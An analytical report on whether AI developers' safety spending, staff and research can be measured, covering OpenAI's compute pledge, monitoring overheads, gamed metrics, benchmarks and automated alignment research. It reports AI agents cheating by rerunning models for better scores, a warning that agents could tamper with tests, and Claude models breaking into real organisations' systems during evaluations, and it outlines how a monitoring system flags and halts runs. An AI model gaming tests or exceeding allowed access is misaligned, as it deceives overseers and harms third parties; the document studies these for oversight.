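One source said OpenAI had never defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the pledge under the last interpretation.

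When American senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, OpenAI replied in a 2024 letter that it was doing so, and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and described work on the safety of current models as additional. Work on a filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a bomb would count under the letter's term, "AI safety", but not under the original wording. The letter also replaced "the next four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

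Tech Brew reports that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. That fits what Kahn's sources told him, although the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people. The size of the shortfall depends on which total the share is measured against. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled by the time the team closed, 1 to 2 per cent of the new total would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the July 2023 stock. This is far below 20 per cent a year but only a little below 5 per cent a year. It also leaves out any work by other teams.

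The evidence is therefore strong that the team got much less than its members and most readers expected. The evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written is weaker, because several very different amounts would satisfy its loose wording.

### Six percentages for one company

The same difficulty arises even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power a year, 60 for research and 40 for serving customers. Of the 60 research units, the safety team uses 2, a system that monitors AI agents uses 4, and training models to follow instructions uses 5.

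| What the developer counts as safety | Units | Share of all computing power | Share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team | 2 | 2% | 3.3% |
| The team and monitoring | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| The team, monitoring and instruction training | 11 | 11% | 18.3% |

The developer could truthfully publish either 2 per cent or 18.3 per cent. Instruction training is the hardest item to classify. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI named one kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a current technique for aligning AI. People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. The same process makes a chatbot useful enough to sell, so a developer would pay for most of it anyway. An auditor measuring what a company gives up for safety should therefore leave it out, though someone asking what keeps the model from doing harm has a reason to include it.

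Now suppose that a few years ago, when the developer had only 10 units, it made a pledge like OpenAI's. The table shows what each reading of the pledge would require today.

| Reading of the 20 per cent pledge | Units a year | Share of today's 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all computing power, as it grows | 20 | 20% |
| A fifth of the earlier stock, every year | 2 | 2% |
| A fifth of the earlier stock, spread evenly over four years | 0.5 | 0.5% |

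The safety team's 2 units are a tenth of what the company promised if the pledge meant a fifth of today's total. If it meant a fifth of the earlier stock every year, the company has kept it exactly. If it meant that fifth spread over four years, the company is giving four times as much as it has to.

"Secured" is ambiguous too, because a company can sign a contract for chips years before they arrive. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments for computing power, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by mid-2026. If contracts count as "secured", a developer with commitments like these that pledged a fifth of its secured compute would promise nearly five times as much in July as in January. The difference would be much smaller if only working chips count.

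### Counting people

Outsiders don't have the payrolls that would seem to make staff easier to count than chips. Olson's remark that AI's safety workers might fit on one transatlantic flight is based on an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. She writes in her column, which Mint republished, that she asked the firm to investigate after the companies declined to give figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

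Glass.ai counted safety staff broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they seemed to do safety work, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, in which companies pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug hunters are not employees, so counting them may inflate the figure, while Glass.ai would miss a researcher with a vague title and no public profile. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, but even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would still be below 7 per cent.

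OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This is a fair point about method. A company with 100 full-time safety researchers and 400 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety could report 100 people, 140 full-time equivalents or 500 people who work on safety. But when a company disputes an outside estimate without publishing its own count, readers can't tell how much to revise the estimate.

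Insiders know more about what their colleagues do, but they also have to decide whom to count. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained. He left out people who worked on the safety of current products. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. An outsider counting members of the Superalignment team would have seen a fall from about 25 to zero when it closed, while Kokotajlo's count fell by about half over several months.

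A small team can also do important work, which is a reason not to judge a research programme by its headcount. Olson notes that at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, a core group of roughly a dozen did most of the protein-folding research that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to make a different point, that tech companies' humanitarian projects attract more attention than their size would suggest.

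AI labour makes headcounts even less informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in the research organisation for every day of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of AI processing a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Two 10-person safety teams could therefore differ more than elevenfold in the machine labour they have. An auditor who counts people should also ask how much computing power each team's agents may use.

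### Staff transfers

A staff transfer is more definite than a staff total, because an auditor can check it against a list of people and a date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that more than 100 others would follow. The earlier group came mainly from teams working on reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). The later group includes some senior technical leaders.

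If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was about right in March, another 100 people would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff. The company says it already had more than 119, which would make the proportional increase smaller. It also matters what the new staff work on. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own, which probably takes many engineers. This work makes theft and sabotage harder, but it doesn't determine whether a model has dangerous goals, and a single total for "safety" would combine both kinds of work.

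Some transfers may change less than they appear to. Anthropic says it is improving its pre-training data to make models better aligned. An engineer who selected that data in October and joined an alignment project in December might still be selecting data, with different criteria. An auditor could compare the engineer's code and assignments from both months. The auditor could also check whether Anthropic hired replacements for the original teams, since the transfers would not slow capability work if it did. Senior leaders would be harder to replace, so their transfer is better evidence of priorities than the total number of transfers.

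### What the compute figures cover

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system reads the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act, and checks their internal activity for signs of trouble. It passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff. If staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, the run stops.

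OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute the system monitored. In the example, the system used 4 units of compute to monitor 20 units of activity. If it monitored 40, it would use 8, and the company could still report an overhead of 20 per cent. In August, the system covered all use of Astra, as well as training and tests in which OpenAI's strongest models could use tools. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings. The total compute used for monitoring has probably risen, though a check that uses less compute may be enough for routine customer requests.

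Spending on monitoring also rises with the activity that makes it necessary. If a developer doubles the work its agents do on capability research and monitors all of it, the monitoring compute counted as safety effort doubles too. The extra monitoring is worth having, but it only keeps pace with the extra risk, so an auditor should report monitoring separately from safety research.

Broad categories can hide how much goes to safety. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected a suggestion that long-term research had become difficult at the company and said that foundational research still accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". That research could be mostly about alignment or mostly about stronger models. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that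 the company had shifted resources towards safety. An auditor needs figures from before and after such a shift to check it.

OpenAI's September post gives some of this detail, which shows that the company keeps suitable records. It tracks how many chips each class of model uses for reinforcement learning. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running Astra-class experiments were used to test safety and security improvements. A company that counted only that class of model over those 18 days could truthfully report a safety share above 50 per cent.

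In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, chip use for that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent. Use for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by about 2 per cent. OpenAI published both figures and described the pattern as substitution. If it had published only the 59.2 per cent fall, outsiders would have thought that safety restrictions had left many chips idle.

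### Anthropic's prospectus

Audited accounts might seem a better source, because misleading investors carries legal risk. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI.

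Investors can't see how much Anthropic spends on safety. Tom's Hardware lists the company's three main costs as the cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety spending probably falls under at least two of them. Alignment experiments would count as research and development, while a filter that checks customers' requests would probably be part of the cost of revenue. The cost of safety staff who deal with governments might be recorded somewhere else.

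The article estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If safety took 6 per cent of that, the proportion Anthropic estimated for research computing in one July week, it would come to about $356 million. The real amount could be quite different, because one week may be unrepresentative and the two totals don't cover exactly the same work. An auditor would also have to add salaries. The accounts are still useful for checking a total. If a developer reported $2 billion of safety computing to a regulator but $1.5 billion of computing for all research to its investors, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

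### Ways to game the count

A developer can raise its safety figure without doing more safety work. Most ways of doing this leave traces in records that outsiders don't see, such as the logs of the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips.

| Method | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A team training a better coding model records its runs as "robustness research" | Read the code and results for a random sample of jobs, and ask which team used the results |
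| Choice of total | The company leaves a new data centre out of the total | Fix the total in advance and compare it with invoices and electricity use |
| Low-priority, idle or old chips | Safety jobs run only at night, on chips nobody else wants | Use scheduler logs to compare waiting times, interruptions and chip types across teams |
| Job titles | Product engineers become "alignment engineers" and keep their old work | Compare payroll and assignments before and after, then interview staff in private |
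| Timing | The company reports one week in which safety researchers ran a large experiment | Keep continuous records and let the auditor pick the weeks afterwards |
| Budgets nobody can use | A team gets an allowance, but managers refuse its requests to run jobs | Compare budgets with actual use, and read the refused requests |

Chips differ so much in speed that a share of chips can be a poor guide to a share of computing. Suppose a tenth of a company's chips go to safety, but each does only a third as much work per hour as the others. Safety then gets only 3.6 per cent of the computing. The New Yorker's detail about the oldest hardware therefore matters if the magazine's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is a share of chips. If it is a share of processing power, it already accounts for the difference in speed.

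Counts of computing hours can hide interruptions. A low-priority job stops whenever a more important one needs its chips, and it loses any work done since it last saved its progress. A job that saves every six hours and is interrupted at random about once every 12 hours of running loses nearly a quarter of its work, but the scheduler still records all its hours as safety computing. An auditor should therefore ask how many hours the experiments used, how many of them finished, and how long researchers waited for them.

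Timing can similarly distort a published average. A developer that gives safety 12 per cent of its computing power in one week and 2 per cent in each of the other 51 has an annual share of 2.2 per cent. If it publishes only the 12 per cent figure, readers may think its annual share is more than five times as high as it is. A company can also mislead readers this way unintentionally, if it has figures for only that week.

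Payroll records, which American regulators already use to check staffing in nursing homes, would show who works at a company and when they changed jobs, but not what they do each day. Private interviews can help, particularly with people who recently moved. An interviewer could ask what they finished last month, who asked for it, and what their manager will reward at the next review. An "alignment engineer" whose bonus depends on coding benchmarks is probably still doing product work.

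After all these checks, the purpose of the work is still hard to establish. Scheduler logs are a fairly reliable record of how many chips a job used and for how long, because the company uses them to run its business. The label giving a job's purpose is less reliable, because a researcher may type it in a hurry or a manager may have told the whole team which label to use. OpenAI already sorts its coding agents' work into six phases, such as designing, building and analysing, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI. But these phases are stages of research, so building a safety test and building a product test fall into the same one.

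Even when people describe their work honestly, some of it has two purposes, and an auditor's decision to count half of it would be arbitrary. It is better to report the narrow and broad totals separately, so that readers can see how much of the figure depends on disputed work.

### Evidence that would settle the disputes

To settle the argument about OpenAI's pledge, an auditor would need an inventory of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and a decision on whether undelivered chips counted as secured. Internal messages and documents from before the announcement would show what the people who approved the pledge thought they were promising, and to whom. Quarterly budgets, refused requests and scheduler logs would show what each team got.

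These records could show clearly whether OpenAI kept its pledge. If all its safety work, broadly defined, uses less than 20 per cent of the 2023 amount by July 2027, the company will have broken the pledge on any reading. If superintelligence alignment alone uses more than that, it will have kept the pledge as written, even though it disappointed the original team. The answer will be less clear if OpenAI reaches 20 per cent only by counting filters and monitoring for current products. This may well be what happens, because OpenAI probably has so much more computing power now that a few months of monitoring could use up the whole amount it promised in 2023. Whether monitoring counts would then depend on the early documents.

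To test the wider question of whether anyone can count safety inputs reliably, a developer could give two auditors the same written definition of safety work and the same random sample of 1,000 computing jobs, and ask them to classify the jobs independently. If one put the safety share at 6 per cent and the other at 7, a regulator could enforce the 5 per cent floor that the AI Futures Project proposes. If they reported 4 and 11, whether the company passed would depend on which auditor it had, and the definition would need more work before it became law. Anthropic could run this trial soon, since METR's evaluators have already worked with its data on computing power and headcount.

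## Whether more safety research means less risk

Even an exact count of a developer's safety researchers and chips would matter only if the researchers produced something useful and their work made the developer's models less dangerous. People who judge developers by their published findings don't have to assume that the researchers produced something useful, but they still have to assume that the work made the models less dangerous.

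### What the companies publish

Publications are the easiest product of safety work to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis, uses the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. It has Google's Gemini model estimate from each title how likely the work is to be about safety, capabilities or something else. It counts a publication as safety work if the probability for safety rounds to one, and fits a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

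Anthropic's curve fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The counts are too unreliable to support that ranking. OpenAI published about six posts a year, so moving one post from "safety" to "other" changes a year's share by about 17 percentage points. For DeepMind, with nearly 80 papers a year, the same change is about one point. Rounding each title's probability adds another error, since ten titles that each had a 40 per cent chance of being about safety would count as no safety publications rather than the expected four.

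The three collections also differ in content. A company blog presents selected work to the public, while DeepMind's index lists papers, many on applications that have little to do with chatbots. Anthropic puts many of its safety reports on a separate Alignment Science blog, so a count of its main research page can miss them. The analysis acknowledges that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams now publish more.

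Developers also keep secret most of their research on making models more capable. A company might run 30 safety projects and 70 capability projects, but publish 20 of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects. Safety would then make up 67 per cent of its publications but only 30 per cent of its projects.

### Padded counts and missing findings

A developer could raise its count of safety papers by splitting one paper into several or by relabelling capability work as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes a milder form of relabelling, in which people assume that anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety work.

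Choosing easy topics is harder to detect because every paper may be honest and correct. Suppose one kind of question takes a month and nearly always yields a paper, while another takes a year and has a one in four chance of yielding one. A team that chose only the first kind would publish, on average, about 48 times as many papers as a team that chose only the second, even though the second kind might be the one that matters for next year's models.

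A count of publications also misses useful unpublished work. A developer that finds a new way to make its model help with a weapon has good reason to tell only the people who can fix it. Other findings may stay private because they would embarrass the company. According to the publication analysis, safety researchers its author knows at DeepMind report more difficulty getting permission to publish, but this is second-hand and the researchers are anonymous.

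Readers can misjudge published work if they don't know about the failures that went unpublished. If a team tests 20 useless training methods at the usual 5 per cent significance level, on average one will appear to work. Readers who see only that one will think the team has made progress. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything the team tried.

### Safety scores and general capability

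Even a real improvement on a safety benchmark may not result from safety research at all. To test for this, Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general capability, such as mathematics and reading. Their capability score was the weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on the capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

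| Benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
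| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as safety progress.

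The choice of metric can produce the same effect. To check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, researchers can use the Brier score or RMS calibration error. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

A higher safety score can reflect a real benefit to users even when such scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods may do less harm, whatever the reason, but the improvement is weak evidence of its developer's safety effort. Greater capability can also add danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

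Those 26 models are now old, and later studies have found further problems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed up to 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying trait explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models. Three traits explained 77 per cent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

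Models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could raise its refusal scores by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. The two refusal tests also ranked the models in much the same order, so reporting both provides little more evidence than reporting one.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get a headline score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

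Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. The AgentHarm score doesn't reflect whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that declines.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about all such correlations. They found a strong trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Among Ren and colleagues' 26 models, a correlation as weak as Discrim-Eval's could easily be due to chance, though the correlations around 80 per cent are unlikely to be.

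### A grade for each company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines many kinds of evidence instead of relying on one count. The institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies for the summer edition. Five companies completed its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, and the institute averaged these grades into an overall grade.

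Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The table sorts the indicators by the kind of evidence they provide, although a few could go in more than one row.

| Evidence | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | Funding, mentoring and model access for outside safety researchers |
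| Process | 20 | Safety frameworks (4); company structure and whistleblowing (4); outside review, outside testing and bug bounties (3); strategy for existential risk; military use; incident reporting; public commitments, statements and policy work (6) |
| Outputs | 11 | Tests for dangerous capabilities (3); safeguards, including watermarks and internal monitoring (4); published safety research; system prompts, behaviour specifications and a report to the G7 (3) |
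| Outcomes | 5 | Safety benchmarks (4); the record of serious incidents and the company's response |

No indicator directly measures how much money, staff or computing power a company gives its own safety work. The five outcome indicators are all among the nine in one domain, Current Harms. If reviewers weighted those nine equally, outcomes would determine only about 9 per cent of the overall grade. But reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

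An outsider can learn from the Index whether a company has published a safety framework or weakened an earlier promise, but it is much harder to learn how dangerous the company's models are. The institute relies mainly on public information, has to assume official statements are true, and admits it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also provides evidence in a company's favour and is itself one of the indicators.

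Small changes in a grade can also reflect changes in the assessment. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade doesn't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, because customers can add the safety controls they need. This could explain some of Mistral's low marks for safeguards, but not its lack of a published safety framework.

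### Automated safety research

AI systems that do safety research can leave a record of every attempt, which makes it easier to see how much work went into a result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy);
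- complying with a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak);
- obeying prompt injections;
- seeking power;
- stating something it knows to be false (deception);
- making claims that its source doesn't support (hallucination);
- letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking);
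- hiding uncertainty.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so raising a score from 40 to 70 per cent closed half the gap. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

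Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than a higher score on one familiar benchmark.

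The comparison with people is less conclusive. The study recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

But the agents could learn from each failed attempt, while the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high.

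Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier developers might have had better ideas, given more time, resources and incentive. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent with the 20 per cent average of six human researchers, but says the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

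A revised version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is appropriate because the agents need a benchmark to work against, and there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed. The revised abstract also adds the word "largely" to the claim that the methods preserve general capability.

An earlier experiment shows that a strong research result can fail to improve a real product. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. For about $18,000, the agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, whereas human researchers had recovered 23 per cent. But the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet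 4 with its production systems. Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so a better trial might produce a different result.

Chen and colleagues later had more success with a model close to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training, and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Anthropic says Sonnet's solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure.

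Measured by the audit alone, a vast difference in effort made a difference of seven points. Much of Anthropic's production training probably addresses problems the audit doesn't cover. If so, the audit understates what the extra effort achieved, but outsiders have no other figure to use.

### More papers or better evidence

The agents wrote a short paper on each method before testing it. They produced 1,601 papers, more than four times the 378 publications in the January analysis of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Many of the methods were variations on one idea, and 98 per cent of those for sycophancy used the same published technique. A developer that counted each paper as a safety publication would appear very productive. Failed attempts also use computing power, so the share of its computing power used for safety would rise whether or not any method worked.

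Some of the extra work may involve cheating. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively could tamper with the tests or hide what they were doing.

Honest agents could still produce a large and misleading body of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training agents to win human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake. If five independent studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes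 all five miss it, that chance is at least 10 per cent, and another hundred studies with the same flaw would not bring it below that.

Cheap research could also make safety claims easier to check. At the study's price of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. Outsiders could afford to repeat such a run, and Anthropic has released the software. The agents described every method before seeing its score, so readers can also see how many methods they tried to find the best one. A developer could require the same of its human researchers.

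### What 18,000 fixes show

Anthropic says it has found and fixed 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is closer to an outcome measure than a count of papers is, since each fix should remove a weakness. But it means little unless we also know how serious the weaknesses were and how many remain. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as saying that the number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. If he is right, the number isn't evidence that Anthropic is unusually careful or unusually insecure.

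A company that searches other organisations' software for flaws could publicise either the total flagged or an estimate of how many are serious, which can be much smaller. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Anthropic's model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had claimed. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

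An auditor could estimate the missing total with a second search. A separate team would examine a copy of Anthropic's systems from before the fixes, without seeing the first list. If it found 1,000 issues and 900 were among the 18,000 on that list, the first search probably caught about 90 per cent, which suggests a total of 20,000 issues, with 2,000 still open. If only 180 were on the list, the estimated total would be 100,000, with 82,000 still open. The second team should use different tools, because two searches with the same model would tend to miss the same flaws and make the estimate too low.

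### Data that would link effort to risk

Comparing companies' spending with their accident records won't show whether more safety research reduces risk, because there are few frontier developers and those with more dangerous models have more reason to spend on safety. Comparing one developer's figures from year to year is also unreliable, because its models may become more dangerous as its safety spending grows.

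Tracking individual projects inside a company would give better evidence. For each project, the developer would record the staff time and computing power used, the failure it was meant to reduce, whether the production team adopted the result, and how the model's behaviour changed. If a company ran 50 projects, adopted 20 and could still measure a benefit from 12 in the finished model, an auditor would know that about a quarter had worked. Measuring the finished model matters because later training can undo a fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

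These records would still not show what would have happened without the work. A developer could test a new safeguard by applying it to a random half of its agents' low-risk tasks and comparing the rates of harmful actions in the two halves. To test the effect of research effort, it could list 40 known failures, randomly choose 20 to receive extra staff and computing power, and compare how the two sets have changed when the next model is ready. Outsiders would keep the tests secret so that neither group of researchers could train the model to pass them.

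A trial with 20 failures in each group would reliably detect only a large effect, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. It would also understate the benefit if a method for one failure reduced others too. Several developers could run the same trial and pool their results. They would have to exclude from the trial any failures too dangerous to assign at random, and publish the results for all the others, whether or not they improved.

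## How much tests and safety cases can prove about rare disasters

Trials like these suit failures that happen often enough to be counted. A model that causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks would get through 10,000 tests without a failure about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean record of that length does little to distinguish it from a model that never causes one. A clean record proves more when the tests are numerous, varied and close to real use.

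### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester wants to know the highest *p* that could plausibly produce no failures, which by convention means at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

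After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 clean trials and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 470,000 trials to support the same claim.

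After *n* tasks without a failure, a tester can't rule out an average of three failures in the next *n*, though the true rate may be far below that bound, or zero. A company whose agent pays invoices might accept that because it can correct a few wrong payments afterwards, but the same result would be a poor basis for accepting the risk of an irreversible disaster.

### Repeated scenarios

Collections of AI tests often contain many near-copies. A developer might run 100 scenarios 100 times each and report 10,000 runs. If every run were independent, 10,000 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. But if a model that behaves safely once in a scenario does so every time, the reruns add no evidence. The developer has then tested only 100 situations, and the bound rises to 3 per cent.

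Most collections fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how alike runs of the same scenario are with a correlation, *r*, between 0 and 1. To estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, they divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 920 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.33 per cent. Running 10,000 different scenarios once each would use similar computing power and prove much more, but it would require writing 10,000 scenarios.

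### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The instructions in each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

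The three incidents involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six came from one evaluation, attacked the same company and were near-copies of one another. Someone who checked a random 10,000 runs would have missed all six about 64 per cent of the time, and would have had to check about 55,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they had sampled whole evaluations instead, so that the four similar runs were all in the sample or all out of it, the chance of missing all six with a sample of 10,000 runs would have been about 80 per cent.

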